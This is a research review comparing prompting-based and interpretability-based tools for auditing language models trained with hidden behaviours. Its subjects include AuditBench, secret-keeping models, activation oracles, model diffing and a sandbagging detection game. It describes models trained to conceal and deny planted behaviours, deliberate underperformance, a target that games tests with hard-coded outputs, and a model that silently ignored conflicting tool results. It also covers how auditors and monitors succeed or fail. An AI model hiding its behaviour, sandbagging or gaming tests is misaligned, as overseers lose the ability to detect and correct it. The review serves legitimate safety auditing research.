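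For those models, interpretability has to outperform conversation with the model. A rate below 3% probably understates how well conversation works, since third-person sampling had drawn information about reward-model biases from the same Haiku model in 11.4% of samples. The gap between the autoencoders and the other tools may therefore be partly due to how the agents questioned the model.

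## AuditBench: prompting tools against internal tools on 56 models

Most of the evidence on SAEs so far comes from one planted objective, so it may not carry over to other behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to widen the test, with 56 target models that an investigator agent audits many times each, using different tools. None of the tools searches the training data, so the benchmark compares talking to a model with reading its internals, the two options open to an outside auditor who has the weights but not the data. Prompting did better on average, but its lead depended on how the researchers trained the targets and how much help the investigator got in using each tool.

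### How the researchers built the targets

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every response. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

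The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

When asked about their behaviour, the resulting document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained ones on 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary. To make the audits harder, the researchers built an automated interrogator that drew out confessions by asking pointed questions and forcing the opening words of the models' replies. A language model then rewrote each confession into a harmless answer. The researchers trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the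 other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO worked better, cutting confessions to about 2% in document-trained models and 1% in demonstration-trained ones. The 56 models come from combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had trained the model to write a user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. The researchers found such messages in 20.3% of 11,060 audit transcripts, nearly all from KTO models. The fault could have distorted the results, because having a model write the user's side is itself an auditing technique, and these models were doing it unasked. The researchers corrected the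 data, retrained the KTO models and reran every experiment. The success rates below come from the corrected version. The March summary gives slightly different rates, such as about 37% for chat alone instead of the corrected 35.5%.

An audit is a fair test only if the target shows its behaviour. All 56 models showed theirs more often than the unmodified Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over an unmodified Qwen3 14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven passed. The Qwen control suggests that these were the smaller Qwen versions of the targets, which Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the Llama ones. If so, the result does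 not directly affect the figures below, but anyone who uses the Qwen versions should first check which of them show their behaviour.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its instructions state that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour and tell it to keep several hypotheses open and test them with small contrasts. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and it wins if any one of them is correct.

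Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools. That makes 896 runs per set and 11,648 in total (own calculation), far more than human teams could carry out, though the runs cover only 14 behaviours.

In every set, the investigator can chat with the target over one or more turns and add to its standing instructions. The baseline set contains nothing else, and each of the other 12 adds one tool.

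Three of the black-box tools depend on the fact that a chat model is still a text predictor and that its concealment training mostly covers answering questions as the assistant.

- **Prefilling** forces the opening words of the target's reply. The investigator might begin a private note that breaks off at "my real goal is to". The target can no longer open with a denial, and the likeliest continuation of such a note is a goal.
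- **User persona sampling** has the target write the user's message. The users it invents tend to resemble those in its training conversations.
- **Text completion** removes the chat format altogether. The target receives the start of a document and continues it, as a model does before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

Each of these also comes in a scaffolded version. The investigator can give a short hint about what to explore, and a helper model, also Haiku 4.5, writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the technique. The tool runs them all on the target and returns every input with its output. Scaffolding gives the investigator no more access to the target than the plain tool does, but one call replaces up to 100 that would each need a new idea.

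The remaining black-box tool provides results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing program that acts out scenarios with a target. The researchers ran Petri's standard set of 106 scenarios on each target beforehand, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations.

Three of the five white-box tools read the target's activations on 50 fixed prompts, mostly questions about hidden aims, such as what the target hopes the user will never ask. The first uses the public Goodfire SAE from the Llama replication, with a language model that discards grammar and formatting features and drops tokens whose features share no theme. The second, the logit lens, translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The third uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

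The other two white-box tools use steering, which changes the target's activations while it responds. The researchers compute the difference between the target's activations on two contrasting texts and add it to the activations during the response. Honesty steering contrasts an honest answer with a dishonest one, while prefill steering contrasts opening words that invite a confession with ordinary ones. The investigator sees the steered response next to the normal one.

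### Scaffolded prompting did best

With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, but the rate varied widely between behaviours. Ordinary conversation reliably reveals some of them, including flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. The investigator also found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. If it did equally well on flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding, its average on the other ten behaviours was about 12% (own calculation). Tools could therefore raise the score only on those ten, most of which chat seldom uncovered.

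The three scaffolded tools did best, with 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 51.6% for prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below chat alone. The gain of 16 to 24 points came from the helper model's varied inputs, not from the investigator's access to the technique alone. This complicates the benchmark's headline comparison, since plain black-box tools did no better than chat either.

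Petri's summaries lowered the score to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, the investigator caught the model that defers to users even when they are wrong. The investigator found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, down from 60.

The results also differ greatly between the four kinds of target:

| How the researchers trained the target | Average of the five white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
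|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT against confession | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations, then SFT | within one point of chat alone | about 31% over both demonstration groups (own calculation) |
| Demonstrations, then KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | see the row above |

Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. The researchers had trained those models on plain documents about PRISM-4 and its odd behaviour, so a model continuing plain text may write another document of the same kind. Used this way, text completion resembles searching the training data with access only to the model. The demonstration-trained models had no such documents to reproduce, and the tool averaged about 31% on them, close to the roughly 34% that chat alone achieved on the easier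 half of those models.

The KTO-trained demonstration models were the hardest targets, with an average success rate of 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group. On these models, nine of the 12 added tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The scaffolded tools' advantage therefore depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and taught the model to hide it.

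### Where the white-box tools helped and where they hurt

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with SFT, where they averaged 6.7 points above chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average by scoring 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of target, so most of the gain came from activation oracles and prefill steering, which may have reached roughly 60% on these models (own calculations). That would be a large gain over chat, but well short of the 86.6% for scaffolded text completion.

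Each of these two tools beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This is weak evidence for the tools, because a useless tool would also beat chat alone on up to half of the behaviours by luck. Large gains on particular behaviours, such as scepticism about AI regulation, are better evidence.

On the KTO models, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. Honesty steering may account for much of this gap, since it scored 22.3% across all targets, 13 points below chat. If it was about as far below chat on the KTO models, the other four tools averaged only 1 to 1.5 points below chat there (own calculation). The chat baseline for each kind of target comes from 224 runs and has a standard error of up to 3 points, so a gap that small could be due to chance. The KTO results are better evidence that SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and prefill steering stopped helping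 than that they made results worse.

Honesty steering may have done badly because of how the researchers computed the steering direction. They took it from one invented conversation with a parenting adviser whose secret instructions are to play down parents' worries. When the user asks whether the adviser is designed to do this, the honest answer admits it and the dishonest answer denies it. A direction computed from this pair may push a model towards admitting to a hidden design whether or not it has one. This fits the investigator's transcripts, in which the steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

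It is more surprising that KTO also removed the benefit of the other white-box tools. As in the Llama replication, the researchers trained their models to conceal the behaviour only in what they write, which should have favoured the white-box tools. One possible reason is that three of these tools read the target's activations while it answers questions about its hidden aims, a subject its training has taught it to avoid. If that training changes what the model represents as well as what it writes, those activations will hold fewer clues. Reading the activations while the target shows the behaviour, for instance while it discusses a new law, would test this explanation.

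### Several tools found the same behaviour

SAE features raised the investigator's score from 1 win in 16 to 8 on the model that is sceptical of AI regulation. That model belonged to the easiest group, the document-trained models with SFT. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each won 15 of 16 runs on it. Activation oracles, another white-box tool, won 14, which is significantly better than chat, but 16 runs are too few to distinguish 14 wins from 15. The oracles' lead over SAEs is suggestive at best, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the two were equally good (own calculation).

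Here, the SAE contributed a topic to ask about, AI policy. The investigator could have found that topic in other ways. A language model that writes a hundred varied prompts will probably include some about AI policy, and an activation oracle can identify the topic directly.

This model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers tuned their tools before the full experiment, for example to choose the threshold at which the SAE tool drops tokens whose features share no theme. All the tools may look better on this model than they would on an unfamiliar one, so the case is weaker evidence of what an SAE would find in a real audit. It would also help to list the active features in targets with other behaviours, because questions about hidden aims might activate features related to AI oversight in any model. An investigator who always asked about AI policy would then be right only on this target.

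Sheshadri and colleagues pair this case with one that only a black-box tool solved. The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everybody else, so an investigator who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing odd. No white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with SFT. The target repeatedly generated users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the investigator then compared how it treated staff from different companies. When the researchers planted the behaviour in the demonstration-trained version, they computed the training loss only on the assistant's messages, but the target still learned what its users were like.

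### The tool-to-agent gap

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each one without an investigator. In one test, they put all of a tool's outputs into a single prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the model's behaviour. In another, they told a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the true behaviour and asked whether each output would lead an uninformed auditor towards it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to raise the investigator's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

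Part of the gap may come from the tests themselves. A judge who knows the answer can recognise clues that a busy auditor would miss, although the researchers told the judge to reject them. For SAEs and activation oracles, the target also answered only one question in the tests, "What is your goal?", whereas the investigator received readings from 50 prompts and had to find the useful ones.

The researchers identify three causes, and the transcripts support each of them.

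The investigator often underuses its tools. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion reliably surfaces some behaviours that the investigator found in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. In the March summary, Sheshadri and colleagues note that agents often called a good tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to chat. The agents also used tools badly. When prefilling, for example, they tended to supply opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

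Another cause is that a noisy tool can draw the investigator away from strategies that work. Investigators that had read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of these runs, the investigator used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which investigators with only chat almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, but few of the 14 behaviours have much to do with it. On the easiest targets, this lowered scores by 5 points compared with chat alone. Honesty steering similarly led investigators to pursue false confessions.

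Recognising that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue. When one target cannot solve a programming problem, it writes code that just returns the results the tests expect and presents this as a solution. The SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the truth, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the target was cheating. The same thing happened with black-box evidence when Petri's summaries described a model that becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

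The SAE's poor average on AuditBench combines cases in which its output contained no useful clue with cases in which Haiku ignored or misread one. Both are evidence against giving an SAE to an auditor like Haiku, but only the first kind is direct evidence against SAEs as a source of information.

### Whether the white-box tools had a fair chance

Defenders of interpretability can object that the researchers did more to help the investigator use black-box tools. The scaffolded black-box tools run new experiments on request and accept a hint about what to look for. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools accept no instructions and return the same readings from the same 50 prompts every time, so an investigator who notices an odd answer cannot check which features were active while the target wrote it. In the SAE tool that Karvonen and colleagues tested, by contrast, the investigator chooses which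 tokens of a conversation to examine. The fixed prompts probably explain why the white-box tools missed the bias towards Anthropic researchers, since the target is unlikely to represent an Anthropic researcher while answering generic questions about hidden aims.

Sheshadri and colleagues also filtered the SAE and oracle outputs in several stages, choosing the thresholds by testing them on the 12 development models. But these filters only remove material, while the black-box scaffolds generate it. A matching white-box scaffold would let a helper model write a hundred scenarios, run them all on the target, and return those in which unexpected features were active. Until someone runs that comparison, AuditBench shows only that scaffolded prompting beats filtered internal readings. The researchers expect that more work on the tools would improve the agent's results.

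Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, showed how much access to the weights can help a purpose-built tool. An introspection adapter is a small set of weight changes that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own trained behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter across them so that each copy would state its own behaviour when asked. They attached this adapter to the AuditBench targets, which had been trained in quite different ways, and gave the adapted models to the standard investigator.

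With the adapter, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. These baselines differ from those in the corrected AuditBench paper, where the leading tool scores 58.0%, so it remains unclear whether the adapter or scaffolded text completion is better. Still, the adapter's 15-point lead over the earlier white-box tool suggests that white-box methods can improve on their AuditBench results. The tool-to-agent gap appeared here too, since the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets (89%), but the investigator succeeded in only 59% of runs.

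The introspection adapter's result is limited support for interpretability in the usual sense. The adapter changes the target's weights, which makes it a white-box tool, but the evidence is still text that the target writes. The method also needs a large collection of models with known behaviours, all built from the same starting model as the target. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives, in which the adapter makes a model report behaviours from the adapter's training set that it does not have. AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses and includes no benign targets, so its score does not reflect this weakness.

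Damage to the target models could also have affected the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that narrow training can harm a model's general abilities and make it a poor stand-in for the models that auditors care about. Across 19 small models with planted quirks, they found that the logit lens recovered more from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). If the AuditBench training harmed the targets, the logit lens may have done worse on them than on undamaged models. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the retrained document-trained KTO models, which kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests. Severe damage to those three is therefore unlikely, but the tests did not measure general knowledge, and the models sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts.

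The other main objection is that Haiku 4.5 is too weak an investigator. A stronger model would probably have tested the programming target for cheating once it saw a feature about programming contests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve. But a stronger investigator would also gain more from black-box tools. It would think of better opening words for prefilling, call text completion more often, and perhaps find more with chat alone, all of which would leave less room for any tool to improve its results.

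A better investigator could help either the white-box tools or the prompting tools more, depending on why Haiku failed. It should gain from a white-box tool that surfaced a good clue Haiku did not follow up, but it would gain nothing from readings that contained no clue, as with the bias towards Anthropic researchers. The researchers' tests without an investigator can help to separate these cases for each target, but only rerunning the benchmark with a stronger model would show how the ranking of the tools changes.

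## Where tools that read internals matched or beat prompting

On AuditBench, scaffolded prompting beat all five white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. White-box tools have done better in other studies, sometimes by a wide margin. The margin depends on how the researchers trained the target model and how much effort they put into the prompting baseline, and both vary a great deal across studies.

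### Secrets that a model will not state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built target models that use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while claiming not to know the user's gender. The last receives an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but will not reveal it.

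The auditor was a small language model that received one conversation with the target, the output of one tool and the type of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word, one at the gender and five at the instruction, and GPT-4 scored how similar the closest of those five was to the real instruction.

The black-box tools included prefilling and user persona sampling, and the white-box tools included the logit lens and SAEs. Because an SAE reports many active features at once, the researchers ranked them by

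score(*f*) = (average activity of *f* on the chosen tokens) × log(1 ÷ *d*)

where *d* is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, the second factor is 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of tokens and 0.7 for one active on half of them (own calculation), so unusual features rise to the top of the list.

On everyday questions, the white-box readings raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before the secret training. These helped only slightly, and only with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama model can partly decode. So the improvement came from something the targets had learned.

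The researchers also asked the targets for their secrets outright, and prefilling and user persona sampling then uncovered the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time. The white-box readings did better than conversation alone but worse than these two methods. A model can refuse to name a secret without representing it internally, so its activations during a refusal often contain no trace of it.

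No tool did well on the secret word, although prefilling did notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. The encoded instructions are a weak test of any tool because standard software can decode Base64. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor too small to decode it.

In an earlier draft of the study, the white-box tools looked far stronger on the secret word. The researchers had trained the word and gender models on little except the secret, which made the tools unrealistically effective. For the final version, the researchers mixed ten unrelated samples into the training data for every one about the secret.

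### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle replaces lists of features or words with direct answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started from a copy of the target's original model and trained it to accept activations as part of its prompt. To query it, they run the target on some text and save the activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a placeholder character for each saved activation, and a question in plain English. Near the start of the oracle's processing, they add each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

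*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, so the oracle can take activations from any layer without further adjustment.

Training used about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about an assistant's standing instructions, using activations from a conversation in which the assistant had those instructions. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it had received, which needs no human labelling. For Llama 3.3 70B, training took 90 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The oracle never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so auditing one is quite unlike anything in its training.

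Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models, writing two questions for each task and keeping whichever worked better on separate validation prompts. The oracles named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. They scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instructions and also beat the earlier white-box methods on gender.

Prompting was a harder baseline to beat. The best black-box method had the target complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is", and the oracles matched or beat it on two of the three tasks. The exception must be the encoded instructions, where prompting had exceeded 90%. Prompting had also exceeded 90% on gender, so the oracles could have beaten it by much only on the secret word, where prompting improved when the request was in another language. The oracles were simpler to use,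 however, since one question replaced procedures of up to four steps that the earlier researchers had tuned for each task.

Asking a model directly is far more effective than using an oracle when nobody has trained the model to hold something back. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name and asked it for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for the three public models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves answered open questions about these facts with more than 80% accuracy.

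The names test also helps check whether such tools recover the input text from the activations and then guess. The favourite food is not in the input, so a correct answer has to draw on what the target learned in training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a more direct check, which gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text and tests whether its answers differ. The paper's improved training recipe produced a significant gain on this check and gains on most of the paper's other tests.

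Oracles are often wrong, and they usually give an answer even when it is a guess, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting detected hallucinations well, so an oracle may add little to many practical tasks.

### Describing activations in free text

Oracle training needs questions whose answers the researchers already know. The natural-language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the Haiku target removes this requirement. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce *h* again. The researchers train both to reduce the average error

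*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. They report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training begins with Claude's summaries of the text up to the chosen token, which brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, and the finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

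This objective rewards descriptions that identify an activation, even if some details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions' claims about the input text, and a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly constant through training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

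The reconstructor is of little help in catching such errors. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did, but only on average. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a simplified stand-in for the real system. The stand-in picked the right activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases when given a true description, and in 94.9% when one claim in the description was made false. The false claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while swapping in the description of a different activation raised it by 23.86 degrees.

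More training does not always make the descriptions better for auditing either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions surface hidden knowledge, show that a hint has misled a model, and expose fabrications the model does not disclose. Every score improved early in training, but longer training could lower some of them. They also improved the scores by extending the method, for example to draw on several layers and positions at once and to make fewer false claims.

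An auditor can still use an unreliable description as a lead, and on the Haiku target, agents without the training data did better with the autoencoders than with other tools. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers noticed through ordinary behavioural testing that Opus sometimes ignored the output of its tools, and white-box tools helped to explain why. In one test they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 before it called the calculator. Attribution graphs, which estimate how far particular features caused an output, supported this account.

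The same audit used the descriptions to look for cases in which Opus represented a situation as a test without saying so. Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being tested. This rule could produce many false alarms. If 1% of descriptions mentioned testing by mistake, it would flag about 39% of transcripts (own calculation). But it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, and both concerned the design of evaluations. The website Noqta, a secondary source, puts the rate at about 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% on real user conversations.

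The model seldom mentioned a test in its text, so searching the transcript for admissions would have missed nearly all of this. A fairer black-box comparison would have a second language model read the transcript and judge how much it resembles a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on their five numerical tests of the descriptions.

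### Comparing a model with its original

A developer who has fine-tuned a model usually still has the earlier version, and model diffing compares the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of various models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position *j*:

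δ*ⱼ* = average of (*hⱼ* after fine-tuning − *hⱼ* before)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning added. The researchers translated this shift into words, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When steered this way, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

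They gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. A second agent received the models' ordinary responses instead. Both could send prompts to the two versions of the model, up to a limit:

| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Found the broad aim | Scored at least 4 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | none | 82% | 24% |
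| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is the widest lead for white-box tools in any of these studies, but the black-box agent could only chat with the target, without prefilling, text completion, or a helper model to write varied prompts. Twenty of the 33 targets had trained on invented documents, and scaffolded text completion did very well on that kind of target in AuditBench. For those targets, "finding the broad aim" required only identifying the documents' general subject. A stronger black-box baseline might have closed much of the gap.

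The lead also depended on how narrow the training was. When every training document concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the shifted part of the activations with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift came from overfitting.

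Adding one ordinary text for every ten invented documents weakened the traces considerably. At a one-to-one ratio, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The smallest Llama model lost some of its planted beliefs with the mixture, but the other models mostly kept theirs. Broad chat training, which is closer to how developers prepare real models, left little or no trace.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models trained on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the activation differences and asked it to describe them. Both the oracle and the method of Minder and colleagues averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice. They outscored black-box agents only slightly. The change from a large lead to a small one fits the overfitting explanation, though the targets also differed in other ways.

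Some diffing methods use an SAE without reading the target's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with a simpler one, and both use only the two models' responses to 1,000 prompts from real users. The SAE method passes the responses through a separate reader model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text than on the other's. The simpler method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of responses, then groups and summarises them.

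The researchers tested each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, measuring how often the described behaviour appeared in a pair of responses (frequency) and, when it did, how often the proposal named the right model (accuracy). The SAE method and the language-model method did about equally well on both measures. The language-model method described behaviour in more general terms. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini, it reported that one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model method detected that a fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. These results count against using SAEs to analyse text, but they do not show what access to the target's activations would have added.

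One of their targets was the secret-keeping model that assumes a female user. Both methods missed this assumption because few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal it. Prefilling had exposed it more than 90% of the time, but the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might plausibly have revealed the assumption. The activation oracle results do not settle whether it would have, because the researchers who wrote the oracles' questions also knew what kind of secret to look for.

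White-box and black-box diffing tied in a direct comparison. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a study at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared them on the AuditBench models. Its white-box method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to break the difference into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. It keeps only the largest pattern, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. The method substantially improved on earlier methods for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for models trained on demonstrations.

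The black-box method compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and the original give to each possible next word, and exaggerates the difference when choosing one. The text then includes words that the fine-tuned model favours slightly more than the original does but would otherwise rarely produce. This method matched the white-box one. It also works without the original model, because a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference. However, it needs the scores, and an ordinary chat interface shows only the words chosen.

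### When black-box access was not enough

The sandbagging game of Taylor and colleagues is the clearest case in which prompting failed. The blue team had no access to the original models, but it had a weaker model known to be harmless for reference. In the first phase, the team relied mainly on black-box methods. It used automated tools to search test transcripts for implausible mistakes, and it tried sixteen standing instructions, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses, to see whether a model's scores rose suspiciously.

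The prompts often helped harmless models at least as much as they helped Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. The team also had the models write users' messages, but in a later analysis the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the other models did. The team gave Cedar only a 25% chance of being a sandbagger and named it as the one model fit for deployment. It gave a 95% chance to a harmless model that was the reference model with inert layers added.

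The team did accuse the other sandbagger, Oak, but partly for the wrong reason. It estimated a 92% chance that Oak was underperforming on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, and a 75% chance that Oak was underperforming on the hacking challenges, where it was sandbagging.

The team's white-box tool in this phase was a linear probe, which turns an activation *h* into a single score, *w* · *h* + *b*. The team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, then trained the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* to tell the resulting activations apart. For each test answer, the team averaged the score over the tokens. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. In analysis after the game, Cedar's scores were also higher when it sandbagged than when it did not.

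The probes were therefore better than the black-box methods at finding Cedar, but they did not change the verdict because the team did not trust them enough. The team had reason for doubt, since the scores also jumped when harmless Baobab used double negatives or repeated the options in a multiple-choice question, and harmless Maple looked suspicious compared with the small set of chats used for calibration. On Oak, the probe failed altogether. The team noticed this because Oak's score did not rise when they instructed it to sandbag, so they disregarded that probe.

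The rules also helped the white-box side, because the red team could train its models against black-box detection methods but not white-box ones. It could still add habits it expected to confuse the probes. The researchers banned training against white-box methods to represent a developer who keeps white-box tests out of training. Without that ban, the probes might have done worse.

The team did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied Goodfire's public SAE to the two sandbagging models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor could read as signs of deliberate failure. But the unmodified Llama's most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, so an auditor might have flagged it as a sandbagger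 too. The researchers knew which models were sandbagging and still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped.

They also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever was holding back a model's performance. The best score under noise averaged 1.094 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 times on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

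The most effective detector was training, which the team could use only in the second phase. The team fine-tuned each model on one worked example from a test and checked how much its score rose. Training is a white-box method because it changes the weights, but it doesn't require interpreting the model's internals, since the evidence is a test score. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, and the team raised its credence from 25% to 96%.

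Training on the hacking challenges would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to do it. The team trained Oak on two other tests, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and cut its credence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. This cleared Oak, which really was sandbagging. The same kind of training raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, and the team continued to accuse Baobab of sandbagging.

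## Separating new information from better questioning

Several of these studies found that a white-box tool raised the investigator's success rate. The tool may have supplied information that no conversation with the model would have revealed. But it may only have led the investigator to ask better questions, in which case better prompting alone would have worked as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. It arises whenever prompting can recover the planted behaviour and the study compares the white-box tool only with a weak prompting baseline.

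Cywiński and colleagues, for example, tried both prefilling and reading the internals of their secret-keeping models. Prefilling did better, but without that comparison the internal readings would have looked like a success for interpretability.

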